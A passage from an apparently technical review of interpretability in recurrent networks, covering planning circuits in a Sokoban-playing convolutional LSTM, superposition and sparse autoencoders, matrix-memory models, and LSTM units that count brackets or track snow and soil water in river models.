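This network stores little in its cell state, unlike the number units in the agreement circuit. Replacing the cell values with their averages at the start of every step lowered the solve rate by 21 per cent, and doing the same to the forget gate lowered it by less than 3 per cent. When the hidden state was averaged, the network solved no levels. The plan persists mainly because the hidden values feed back through the kernels at every tick.

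### How a path grows and how a wall prunes it

Kernels that read the board start short path fragments at boxes and targets. Extension kernels then lengthen each fragment one square at a time. In the "right" channel, a forward kernel passes activity to the next square on the right, and a backward kernel passes it to the left, which extends a path back from a target. Turn kernels pass activity between channels, for example from "down" to "right". These turn kernels have smaller weights, so paths tend to continue straight.

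Other weights put negative values at targets and obstacles, which stops a path from running past them. The extension kernels pass on negative values as well as positive ones, so a negative value at a dead end spreads back along the path and weakens it. Short-term channels for different directions inhibit each other at the same square, and the strongest usually suppresses the others.

An invented board shows these parts working together. B is the box, T the target and # a wall, with more walls around the outside:

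```
     1  2  3  4
a    .  .  .  .
b    .  B  .  #
c    .  .  #  .
d    .  .  .  T
```

Pushing the box right to b3 would trap it there for good. The solution is to push it down twice and then right twice.

Suppose that at each tick, every planned move gains half the value of the moves directly before and after it on its path. At the box's square, each direction also loses a fifth of its rival's value if that is positive. The wall at b4 subtracts 1 from "right from b3" at every tick, and all values stay between −1 and 1. We follow only six moves and start with a slight preference for pushing right:

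| Tick | Right from b2 | Right from b3 | Down from b2 | Down from c2 | Right from d2 | Right from d3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.52 | −0.70 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.11 | −1 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 3 | −0.44 | −1 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | −1 | −1 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At tick 1, the path growing down from the box meets the one growing back from the target. The wall has already made "right from b3" negative, but "right" still leads at the box's square. At tick 2, that negative value reaches the box's square and "down" takes the lead, so the plan changes before the player has touched the box. If the wall added 1 instead of subtracting it, "right" would still lead at tick 4, by 1 to 0.62.

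The real network behaved similarly on a 20 × 20 level. A path growing backward from the target went straight at a fork, then turned and hit a wall. Negative values spread back to the fork, and the path grew along the other branch. When the researchers made the values at the wall positive, the network planned a route through the wall.

### Testing the account

Taufeeque and colleagues first tested which channels need to carry memory. They replaced chosen channels with the values the network would compute from the previous board alone, starting from a state of zeros. This removes older memory but keeps recent computation. Replacing the 59 path channels lowered the solve rate by 57.6 per cent, and replacing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent. To compare groups of equal size, they also replaced 37 random path channels, which lowered it by 41.3 per cent. The path channels therefore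 hold most, but not all, of the memory needed to solve levels.

They then edited channels according to their labels to make the player take a different action. The best published probe results are included for comparison:

| What they edited | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Next move, across the board | 99.7% |
| Next move, at the player's square | 98.9% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
| Probe for box movement | 82.5% |
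| Player-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Probe for player movement | 20.7% |

For boxes, the labelled channels were only slightly better than the probe, and the error margins overlap. The gain is much clearer for the player's path. The player-movement channels affect the action only when the player isn't pushing a box, and the test included both situations, which helps to explain their lower score.

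To test pruning, the researchers searched 512 levels for cases in which a planned move lost more than half its strength in one step, just after a neighbouring square on the path had turned negative. Making the neighbour positive prevented the loss in 85.1 per cent of cases in long-term channels and 48.9 per cent in short-term ones. They attribute the lower figure to negative values that serve other purposes in short-term channels, such as the competition between directions. The test included only cases with a negative neighbour, so it doesn't show what share of all abandoned plans this mechanism accounts for.

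Competition between routes was tested on a level with two equally good ones. Normally one route soon suppressed the other, but both stayed active when the kernels between the "down" and "right" channels were set to zero.

Reading the weights also led to a fix. The 2024 study had found that the network failed on zigzag levels larger than 15 × 15, however long it waited. The channel maps showed that activity faded as paths grew longer. Multiplying the recurrent kernels by 1.2 let the network solve zigzags up to 25 × 25. With a factor of 1.4, plans on a 40 × 40 level got stuck in loops. A probe can detect that a plan is incomplete, but it wouldn't identify which weights to change.

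### Does the network compare plans?

The 2024 study found plans but no sign that the network scores several of them and picks the best. It concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in that sense. The 2025 study argues that the strength of a path's activity serves as the path's score. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues go further in their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, and call the network a concrete example of a "mesa-optimizer", a trained system that itself optimises for a goal.

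Unusually, the score doesn't measure a path's length. In one experiment, the researchers started the network with two partly drawn paths, of 13 and 7 moves, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer path because that path reached the target with stronger activity. When the longer path had three squares left and the shorter one had two, the network chose the shorter one. It normally prefers short paths because they connect sooner. The network drops bad paths and chooses between alternatives, which supports calling the process a search, but it chooses through local competition at each square, and there is no sign that it computes a total for each complete plan.

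### What remains unexplained

The account doesn't explain what determines when the network switches from one box to another, which it sometimes does partway through a plan to save steps. Moving the player by one square or slightly changing an obstacle can also alter the plan for no apparent reason. Paths tend to grow towards boxes and targets within 10 to 15 squares, and the researchers don't know why. Some of the 21 unlabelled channels seem to matter on harder levels.

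The extension pattern is clear in averages over many kernels, but most of the individual "down" kernels that the researchers plotted do not match it. A stricter test of the description would be to write the algorithm as a program and measure how often it chooses the same moves as the network.

The main features seem to recur across training runs. An automatic labelling method found short-term and long-term path channels in four more networks with different random starting weights. All four had similar extension kernels, and most showed the competition between directions.

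### Why this network was readable

The state has the same layout as the board, so an analyst can lay a channel over the level and compare it with the player's later moves. Those moves also provide exact labels for every square without human annotation.

Shared weights make the connections readable too. A 3 × 3 kernel between two channels has nine weights, whereas connecting every square of one 10 × 10 map to every square of another would take 10,000. A push moves a box by one square, so a kernel that covers only neighbouring squares can express this rule directly.

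An ordinary LSTM lacks the layout and shared weights of a convolutional one, and it may not learn the same method. When Guez and colleagues replaced the convolutional modules with ordinary LSTMs, the network solved 74 per cent of levels instead of 99. Extra steps at the start did not clearly improve an ordinary LSTM's performance.

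## Features spread over many units

An ordinary LSTM has no board-like layout, so something else would have to cause it to store a feature in one unit, such as unit 17, rather than in a mixture of units 17 and 300.

### Why single dimensions can mean something

Suppose unit 1 tracks quotations and unit 2 tracks plural subjects. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees replaces their values (a, b) with

```
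(0.707a − 0.707b,  0.707a + 0.707b)
```

The new pair holds the same information, but each unit now depends on both features.

A linear output layer can compensate for this rotation. If the hidden values are (0.8, 0) and the output weights are (4, 0), the score is 3.2. After the rotation, the hidden values are (0.566, 0.566), and rotating the weights to (2.83, 2.83) gives 3.2 again. If only an output layer used the state, there would be no reason for training to favor one set of axes over another.

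The gates can't compensate for the rotation. Suppose both cell values are 1 and the network has to forget the quotation but keep the plural. In the unrotated version, forget gates of 0 and 1 do this, leaving (0, 1). In the rotated version, the cell values are (0, 1.41) and should become (−0.71, 0.71), but no forget gate can turn 0 into −0.71. The network could add the difference, but the difference depends on both units' current values, so the network would have to compute it each time.

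The tanh causes a similar problem. It turns cell values of (2, 0) into (0.96, 0). Rotating the values by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 1.41), which tanh turns into (0.89, 0.89), and rotating back gives (1.26, 0).

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls axes "privileged" when something in a network's design makes them special, such as a function that acts on each dimension separately. Word embeddings have no privileged axes, because multiplying the embeddings by any invertible matrix and the next layer's weights by its inverse leaves the network's outputs unchanged. An LSTM's units are privileged axes, because the only such changes that preserve its outputs are reordering the units and flipping their signs.

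How much the axes matter depends on the gates. If two units always have equal forget gates and their cell values are small enough for tanh to be nearly linear, the network can store a rotated mix of their contents and work almost as well. Separate units should therefore help most with features that the network must erase at different times, and less with a running total that lasts for a whole review. This would fit both the quotation units and the line attractors described earlier, though nobody seems to have tested it.

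Privileged axes permit a local code without forcing one. As Elhage and colleagues point out, features often fail to line up with privileged axes.

### Are selective units important?

*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (Morcos, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) makes the best-known case against relying on selective units. It cites the sentiment unit as an example of the field's interest in such units, but none of the three networks it tested was an LSTM: they were a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for the CIFAR-10 photographs, and a 50-layer one for ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection.

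They measured how selective each unit was for one class of image:

```
selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)
```

Here μ_max is the unit's highest average value for any class, and μ_rest is its average for all the other classes. A unit with averages of 0.9 and 0.1 has a selectivity of 0.8. Morcos and colleagues then removed units and measured the damage. In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage, although early layers produced most of that effect. They warn that studying highly selective units may be misleading.

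They also found that networks forced to memorise random labels depended more on individual units than networks trained on true labels did. Among 200 networks trained on the same photographs, the five that did best on new images withstood the removal of units better than the five that did worst.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy is the wrong measure. In a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of place, removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but lowered accuracy by 23 per cent for youth hostels and 15 per cent for bedrooms. A 23-point loss in one class out of 365 lowers the average by only 0.06 points. Selectivity did predict how much accuracy fell in the worst-affected class when a unit was removed.

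When a unit is removed, the damage to the worst-affected of 365 classes will look large partly by chance. To control for this, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer at random, removed the rotated directions, and measured the damage to the worst class in the same way. Removing these directions did less damage than removing real units. This is good evidence that the unit axes are special in those networks, and the same comparison would work for an LSTM.

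Their reply also fits the agreement results, where the damage from removing a number unit was concentrated in a few sentence types.

Redundancy is another reason for caution. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Amjad and colleagues confirmed the original result for single units, but selectivity seemed mildly beneficial when they removed several units at once. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) penalised selectivity during training instead of ablating units. In one convolutional network, they reduced average selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with an accuracy loss of about 2 per cent. They also checked that the selectivity had not moved to rotated axes.

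So these networks don't need selective units, but an ordinarily trained network may still use the ones it has. None of these image networks has memory cells with separate forget gates either, so the results give little evidence about whether losing selective units would harm an LSTM more. Running a version of the penalty experiment on an LSTM could measure the harm, but it would need another formula, because this one assumes that values are never negative. An LSTM unit that averages 0.6 for one class and −0.5 for the rest would get a meaningless selectivity of 11.

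Hu and colleagues recommend testing whether a single unit or a population carries a feature. An analyst who finds a selective unit should check whether the rest of the population also carries the feature, and one who finds a population code should check whether a few units would be enough to carry it.

### More features than units

A network can store more features than it has units if the features are rarely present together. Researchers call this superposition. For example, three features can share two units if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

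```
A = (1, 0)     B = (−0.5, 0.87)     C = (−0.5, −0.87)
```

To read a feature, a later layer multiplies the two unit values by the feature's direction, adds the results and replaces negative totals with zero:

| Features present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Totals for A, B, C | After removing negatives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
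| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), includes an example with three features. Single features come through perfectly, pairs come through at half strength, and all three together look the same as none.

Ablation is misleading here. Setting unit 1 to zero removes A completely but leaves B and C at 0.75. An analyst would probably call unit 1 "the A unit", although it also carries part of B and C.

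A linear probe can also give mediocre results for a feature that later layers can read almost perfectly. Suppose a unit is 1 when only feature A is present, −1 when only feature B is present, and 0 otherwise, and each feature is independently present 5 per cent of the time. By the survey's formulas, the best linear readout explains half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are, while a readout that sets negative values to zero explains about 95 per cent.

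Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce superposition. They trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the networks gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the networks stored four of them as two opposite pairs. At 90 per cent, they stored all five in a pentagon. These were not recurrent networks, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how far the results generalise.

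An LSTM's gates could do the filtering. If the total is r, a gate of σ(12r − 6) is 0.998 when r is 1 and nearly zero when r is 0 or −0.5. But superposition should be awkward in the cell state. To forget A and keep B, the network would have to change the cell values from (0.5, 0.87) to (−0.5, 0.87), but a forget gate can't change a value's sign. Features that share cells would be easier to manage if the network could also forget them together.

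A unit can respond to several features without superposition. In the rotated pair at the start of this section, both units respond to both features, but the two features fit in two dimensions and their directions don't overlap.

### Finding directions

If the analyst has labels, the simplest direction is the difference between the average states with and without the feature. In the earlier example of two units with values 0.2q + 0.6s and 0.2q − 0.6s, where q marks quotations, this difference is (0.2, 0.2), and projecting onto it cancels s and leaves q.

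This works only because q and s are unrelated. If s were on average 0.1 higher inside quotations, the difference would be (0.26, 0.14). The projection would be 0.08q + 0.072s, so s would affect it almost as much as q. A logistic regression trained on both units would still find the right direction, because it is fitted to give the best separation, which depends on how the units vary together.

A change of axes can sometimes separate several stored items that are mixed together in the ordinary units. *Episodic Memory Theory for the Mechanistic Interpretation of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) does this for recurrent networks that repeat a list of inputs, so that the items can be plotted individually.

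Without labels, a common method is a sparse autoencoder. It is a small network that an analyst trains on recorded states x to rebuild each one from a few active parts:

```
encoder:  z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)
decoder:  x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec
loss   =  ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σ|z|
```

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The vector z can have many more entries than x, but the L1 penalty in the loss pushes most of them to zero for any given state. Each column of W_dec is a direction in the state space. The analyst looks at the text where the matching entry of z is active to see whether that entry tracks one feature. In the three-feature example, an autoencoder with three entries could rebuild every state with only one active feature exactly by using A, B and C as both its encoder and decoder weights.

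The penalty also shrinks the active entries. Suppose one feature has the value 1, its direction has length 1, and λ is 0.1. The loss is then lowest at z = 0.95. Some versions avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest entries.

A good reconstruction doesn't prove that the autoencoder has found the network's own features. Hu and colleagues note that its features are not the only possible decomposition, and *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that their interpretability can vary between training runs. More worryingly, the survey by Shi and colleagues reports that autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common tests.

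Sparse autoencoders may also be unnecessary if single units already carry the features. Taufeeque and colleagues trained them on the Sokoban network's 32 hidden values at each square, one per channel. Every interpretable feature the autoencoders found was already present in a single channel. For features that track the player's actions, single channels had F1 scores 5.9 per cent higher on average than the autoencoder features, and linear probes on all the channels did no better than single channels.

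### When the memory is a matrix

Newer recurrent language models often store a matrix instead of a vector. In xLSTM 7B, according to Beck and colleagues, each memory is updated and read roughly as follows, leaving out some scaling:

```
C_t = f × C_(t−1) + i × k vᵀ
output = C_tᵀ q
```

The key k, value v and query q are vectors that come from the current input. The product k vᵀ is a matrix whose entry in row a and column b is k_a × v_b. A later query that resembles k retrieves v. Each block of the model has eight such memories of 256 × 512 numbers, so the 32 blocks hold about 33.6 million numbers in total.

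None of these numbers corresponds to an LSTM unit. The forget gate f and the input gate i are single numbers for a whole memory, so no entry has gates of its own. The rows can also be rotated freely. Suppose the memory stores the value (2, 3) under the key (1, 0), and (5, 1) under (0, 1). Rotating all keys and queries by 45 degrees changes its contents:

| | Row 1 | Row 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | (2, 3) | (5, 1) |
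| Rotated | (−2.12, 1.41) | (4.95, 2.83) |

The rotation changes every stored number, but the rotated query for the first item, (0.707, 0.707), still retrieves (2, 3). The weights that produce the keys and queries can include the rotation, so training does not favour the original rows. The columns cannot be rotated as freely because the output gate acts separately on each dimension of the retrieved vector. An analyst could therefore study individual output dimensions, but each one summarises a whole column of the memory.

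#### Sparse autoencoders for matrix writes

A single write, k vᵀ, is a more natural thing to analyse. In *WriteSAE*, Young (2026) trained sparse autoencoders whose parts, called atoms, are matrices of this form. The main experiments use Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with recurrent layers called Gated DeltaNet. Young recorded the memory matrices in three layers on 5,000 texts and trained the autoencoders to rebuild each matrix from a few atoms. An atom needs 256 parameters, compared with 16,384 for an unrestricted matrix of the same size.

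To test an atom, Young replaced the model's own write with the atom at a position where the atom was active, then let the model continue. The score was how far the model's final predictions moved from the unmodified ones. The atom did better than deleting the write at 92.4 per cent of 4,851 positions. A similar test on Mamba-2-370M, a different recurrent model, gave 88.1 per cent.

Beating deletion is a fairly low bar. The median change in the predictions, measured as KL divergence (0 means no change), was:

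| Layer | Atom inserted | Write deleted | Random atom inserted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.07 | 2.82 | 3.58 |
| 9 | 0.40 | 1.09 | 2.02 |
| 17 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.43 |

In layers 1 and 17, inserting the atom still disturbed the predictions about 70 per cent as much as deleting the write. The atoms capture something about the writes but are poor substitutes for them in those layers.

Young also derived a formula for how much an added atom changes the score of a later token. The formula multiplies together the forget gates in between, the match between the atom and the query, and the match between the atom and the output weights. In an LSTM, later forget gates shrink an earlier write in a similar way. For eight atoms, the formula explained a median of 98 per cent of the variance in the measured changes. In another test, Young used the formula to choose what to write at a single position.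 The target's score moved in the predicted direction 84.6 per cent of the time, but the correlation between the predicted and actual sizes of the change was only 0.16.

Writing the chosen direction at three positions, at three times the usual strength, raised the share of continuations containing the target token from 33.3 to 100 per cent in the 300 trials with tokens that the model had initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th. The rate over all 1,200 trials was 25 per cent, so none of the other 900 succeeded.

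Individual atoms also vary between training runs. When Young retrained the autoencoder from other random starting values, fewer than 1 per cent of the atoms had a close match. In the larger Qwen3.5-4B, atoms beat deletion only 48 per cent of the time, about the rate expected by chance, even though that autoencoder rebuilt the memory more accurately. Better reconstruction evidently does not guarantee more useful atoms. Young did not test xLSTM, but its writes have the same form, so it should be possible to apply the method there.

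### Combinations of roles and fillers

Some information is hard to describe as a list of independent features. If a network represented "cats chase dogs" by adding one vector per word, "dogs chase cats" would get the same representation. A tensor product representation avoids this by multiplying each item's vector (the filler) by a vector for its position (the role), then adding up the products:

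```
state = W (Σ filler_i ⊗ role_i) + b
```

The symbol ⊗ stands for the same kind of product as k vᵀ above. The matrix W turns the result into an ordinary state vector and can mix its entries in any way.

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) tested whether trained networks use this structure. They fitted the formula to a network's states, then gave the formula's output to the part of the network that produces the answer. If the answers stayed correct, the formula had captured the information that part needs.

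The study's only recurrent networks are GRUs, which were trained to copy, reverse or interleave lists of up to six letters. The other networks are multi-layer perceptrons, transformers and seven large language models, so the study provides no direct evidence about LSTMs. For the ten GRUs that reversed lists, the formula gave the correct answer at least 99.98 per cent of the time when each role combined a letter's position from the left with its position from the right. Using only the position from the left worked poorly. A scheme with 729 roles based on neighbouring letters also did worse than the combined-position scheme, which had 21 roles, so the number of parameters alone doesn't explain the success. *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations* (2018) earlier reported close approximations for recurrent networks that reproduce sequences.

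McCoy and colleagues also edited the states of a large language model. When they edited its states for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that "clever" described the object instead of the subject, the model behaved as if the lawyer were clever. This is evidence that the model uses the structure. The researchers don't claim that networks compute tensor products, and a successful formula may contain distinctions that the network doesn't make.

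A search of single units can miss a multiplicative code. Suppose a unit's value is 0.5 when the letter M comes first, −0.5 when M comes last, and 0 when M is absent. If the two positions are equally common, the unit's value has no correlation with the presence of M, even though the unit responds to M every time. An analyst can look for such cases by scoring units on combinations, such as "M in first place", as well as on M alone.

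### Checking whether a feature is spread out

An analyst can rank the units on one part of the data, train a new probe on the best 1, 10, 100 and so on, and plot accuracy on held-out text against the number of units kept. Removing the best units and training a probe on the rest gives a second curve. The two are needed together, as three invented networks with 1,000 units show:

| How the feature is stored | Best unit | Best 10 | Best 100 | All but the best | All but the best 10 |
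| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One dedicated unit | 98% | 98% | 98% | 50% | 50% |
| Ten exact copies | 98% | 98% | 98% | 98% | 50% |
| 1,000 weak units | 55% | 65% | 88% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The weak units in the last row make independent errors, which real units don't, so a real curve would rise more slowly. The first curve looks the same for one dedicated unit as for ten copies of it. The sentiment unit shows why the second curve matters, since 100 random units usually beat it on short reviews.

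These curves show where a probe can find the feature, but the analyst needs the single and group ablations described for agreement to learn what the network uses. If removing a group of units hurts performance but removing any one of them does not, the feature is either duplicated or spread out. The ten short-range number units behaved this way on easy sentences. Removing a few directions can have as much effect as removing many units, as when erasing five SVCCA directions hurt translation about as much as erasing 50 top-ranked units.

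Whether units are set to zero or to their average also matters for groups. Morcos and colleagues found that setting many units to their averages did more damage than setting them to zero, perhaps because zero is a common value in their networks, though it may not be in an LSTM.

Finally, the analyst can rotate the recorded states at random and plot the first curve again. A probe on all the rotated dimensions does as well as before, because a rotation loses no information. If accuracy with only a few dimensions is also unchanged, the original units were no better than arbitrary directions for that feature. If high accuracy takes far fewer original units than rotated dimensions, the feature is at least partly aligned with the original units.

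## Checking units against quantities known from outside

An analyst may misidentify what a unit tracks even when the unit clearly stands out, and ordinary text rarely provides an exact standard to check against. It therefore helps to try a method first on a task where the analyst can calculate the quantity the network should track. If the method can't find a counter in a network that has to count, there is little reason to trust its results on ordinary text such as film reviews.

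Artificial bracket languages are useful here because a network has to track how many brackets are open to tell whether a string is balanced. Testing it on strings longer than any in the training data shows whether it learned the rule or only how to handle a limited range of lengths. The parenthesis language in the LSTMVis demonstration was a weaker test because its digits indicated the nesting level.

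### A unit that counts brackets

A unit can store the number of open brackets as its cell value. It needs a forget gate of 1, an input gate of 1 at every bracket, and a candidate value of 1 at "(" and −1 at ")". At any other character, the input gate should be 0 so the count stays the same. Real gates never quite reach 0 or 1, so the table for "(()())" also gives the cell values for gates of 0.993 and candidates of ±0.995, as in the invented quotation unit.

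| Character | Candidate | Exact cell value | Hidden value, output gate 1 | Cell value with imperfect gates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ( | 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.99 |
| ( | 1 | 2 | 0.96 | 1.97 |
| ) | −1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| ( | 1 | 2 | 0.96 | 1.95 |
| ) | −1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| ) | −1 | 0 | 0 | −0.05 |

The imperfect unit is close enough here, but it fails on deep nesting. After 100 opening brackets in a row its value is 72, and it returns to zero after only about 59 closing brackets. A counter needs a forget gate much closer to 1 than a quotation unit does, because the leak is proportional to the count.

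An analyst looking for a counter should plot the cell state c rather than the hidden state, because the hidden state is computed from tanh(c), and tanh flattens large values. For example, counts of 5 and 6 give hidden values of 0.99991 and 0.99999.

### Why an LSTM can count and a GRU can't

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, point out that these gate values are all at the ends of their ranges. Training can approach them simply by making weights larger, and they don't depend on the current count. The GRU updates its state differently:

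```
h_t = z × h_(t−1) + (1 − z) × g
```

A GRU's new state is a weighted average of the old state, with weight z, and the candidate g, which lies between −1 and 1, so the state never leaves that range. A GRU could still count in small steps, but the gate would have to change with the count. To add 0.01 with a candidate of 1, z must be 0.98 when the state is 0.5 and 0.90 when it is 0.9. Such intermediate gate values are hard to learn and to keep stable.

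*On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) supports the distinction by proving that GRUs with finite precision are exactly as powerful as finite automata, which have a fixed number of states and can't count without limit. An LSTM has a limit too, because in 32-bit arithmetic adding 1 has no effect from about 16.8 million, but no test of this kind comes near that.

Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM and a GRU, each with ten units, to recognise strings of *n* a's followed by *n* b's, with *n* up to 100. The LSTM was still correct at *n* = 256. The GRU made mistakes within its training range, accepting one b too many whenever *n* was above 38. The researchers also trained both types on strings with *n* c's added at the end. On random test strings, the LSTM scored 100 per cent without the c's and 98.6 per cent with them, and the GRU scored about 87 per cent in both cases.

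The recorded states explain the difference. The LSTM had units that counted up and down, including two counters for the language with c's, while the GRU's states were much harder to interpret. The LSTM's eventual errors also match its counter's errors. Weiss and colleagues explain that its gates were not fully saturated, so it might add 0.99 for each a and subtract only 0.98 for each b. At those rates, 100 of each would leave about 1 in the cell, and one extra b would bring it back to about zero. Beyond *n* = 256, the network did begin to reject the correct strings and accept those with one extra b.

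### Several counters at once

These strings need a counter that rises once and falls once, whereas ordinary brackets make the count rise and fall repeatedly. Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019), in *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, tested this with four languages:

- Dyck-1 has one kind of bracket, which must balance.
- Shuffle-2 has two kinds, and each must balance separately, so "([)]" is valid.
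- Shuffle-6 has six kinds with the same rule.
- Dyck-2 has two kinds that must also nest properly, so "([)]" is invalid.

At each character, the network had to predict every character that could legally come next, and a single wrong prediction made the whole string count as an error. Training strings had 2 to 50 characters. The table gives the median accuracy over ten runs, in per cent, on strings of 52 to 100 characters:

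| Language | Units | Plain recurrent network | GRU | LSTM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dyck-1 | 3 | 7.19 | 84.38 | 100 |
| Shuffle-2 | 4 | 2.75 | 93.12 | 99.35 |
| Shuffle-6 | 8 | 0.15 | 85.14 | 98.14 |
| Dyck-2 | 4 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

In a Shuffle-6 network, six of the eight cell values each moved in parallel with the count of a different kind of bracket. An LSTM with one unit learned Dyck-1, and one with two units learned Shuffle-2. In some networks, Suzgun and colleagues also found units that counted the length of the input, much like the position units in translation networks.

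Counting fails on Dyck-2 because the order of the open brackets matters. After "([" and after "[(", one bracket of each kind is open, so two counters hold the same values, but the next closing bracket must be "]" in the first case and ")" in the second. The network needs something like a stack, where the last item added comes out first. In theory, a single number can hold a stack. Weiss and colleagues mention a construction that adds an item by dividing the number by 4 and adding 1/4. But removing the item requires multiplying by 4, which a forget gate can't do because its value can't exceed 1.

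Suzgun and colleagues generated the Shuffle-2 strings with the Dyck-2 grammar and changed only the correct answers, so unusual strings do not explain the failure. This also means that the Shuffle-2 networks never had to handle crossed brackets such as "([)]". Even on Dyck-2 strings of up to 50 characters, the best LSTM got only 48 per cent right. Its cell values showed repeating patterns that looked like a complicated form of counting, with no clean counter and no visible stack.

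Accuracy alone can mislead about whether a network has learned a stack. Suzgun and colleagues trained a four-unit LSTM on an easier version of the task, predicting only the last bracket of a Dyck-2 string. It reached perfect accuracy, but its states again looked like counting. Counting is enough for this task because exactly one bracket is open just before the end of a valid string, so the kind with a count above zero determines the last bracket.

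The evidence for the counters comes from plots, but it is unusually strong because the cell values match an exact quantity at every step. An intervention would complete the evidence. Adding 1 to the cell value of the square-bracket unit should make the network allow one extra "]" later, without changing its predictions for the other five kinds.

### Snow and soil water in river models

River flow provides a harder version of the same test. The flow on a given day depends on water that fell long before and was stored as snow, soil moisture or groundwater. A network that predicts flow from weather should benefit from tracking these stores, and hydrologists have estimates of them.

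Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues (2019), in *NeuralHydrology*, trained a separate ten-unit LSTM for each of two American river basins. In one basin, 56 per cent of precipitation fell at temperatures below freezing, and in the other none did. Each network took 365 days of precipitation, temperature, solar radiation and vapour pressure as input and predicted the flow on the last day. The networks scored 0.76 and 0.72 on the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average flow.

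Several cell values correlated above 0.5 with snow or soil-water stores, although the networks had never received those as inputs or targets. The data contained no measurements of the stores, so Kratzert and colleagues used estimates from a conventional hydrological model. They call this far from optimal but expect the model's trends to be right. A high correlation therefore shows agreement between two models driven by the same weather, and both could be wrong about the real snow or soil water.

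In one year that Kratzert and colleagues examined with integrated gradients, precipitation raised the value of the cell most correlated with snow and solar radiation lowered it, as expected for snow. Both mattered only when temperatures were near or below freezing. They also found that the predicted flow in the snowy basin depended on about the previous 140 to 150 days of weather during the spring melt, but on fewer than 20 days in late summer, so the network does use the winter's weather in spring. But that result concerns the whole network and doesn't show that the information passes through the snow cell.

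Other results fit less well. Several cells correlated with both the upper and the lower soil store. The lower store feeds the steady part of a river's flow, yet correlations with it were higher in the basin where that part was smaller. Kratzert and colleagues couldn't explain why.

#### A simulated river with known stores

One way to get exact reference values is to simulate the river. In *Physics Guided Machine Learning Methods for Hydrology*, Khandelwal, Xu and colleagues (2020) generated 200 years of data with SWAT, a standard hydrological model, and trained an LSTM on the simulated flow. The soil water and snowpack that caused this flow were also simulated, so their values were known exactly.

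The flow network had hidden values that resembled each store, but the agreement was not very high. In particular, the snow unit declined much more gradually in spring than the snowpack did. Training separate LSTMs to predict the two stores and feeding their outputs to the flow network reduced its typical error on test years from 0.72 to 0.50. The plain network had evidently not learned everything useful about the stores.

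#### Probes across Britain

Kratzert and colleagues compared cells one at a time, which misses a water store that several cells carry together. *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks* (Lees, Reece and colleagues, 2022) used linear probes on all 64 cell values of a single LSTM trained on 669 British catchments, the areas of land that drain into each river. Each store had one elastic-net probe, shared across all catchments. The reference values came from ERA5-Land, a global dataset that calculates soil moisture and snow from weather records.

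The median correlation was between 0.85 and 0.90 for the top three soil layers and 0.77 for the deepest, which starts a metre down. For snow it was 0.84, across the 33 catchments with enough snow to test. That corresponds to 71 per cent of the variance (the correlation squared), not the 84 per cent that Lees and colleagues report. A snow probe trained on all 669 catchments failed, with every weight set to zero. An analyst could easily miss other features that are rare in the data for the same reason.

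The probes followed changes in soil moisture well but often got a catchment's average level wrong. A single linear formula has only one constant term for the whole country, and adding a separate constant for each catchment largely fixed the problem.

The correlation also depends on the reference data. Its median was 0.64 when a satellite estimate of soil moisture replaced ERA5-Land. The two datasets had a median correlation of only 0.50 with each other, so a low score may come from errors in the reference data rather than from the network.

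#### Newer work

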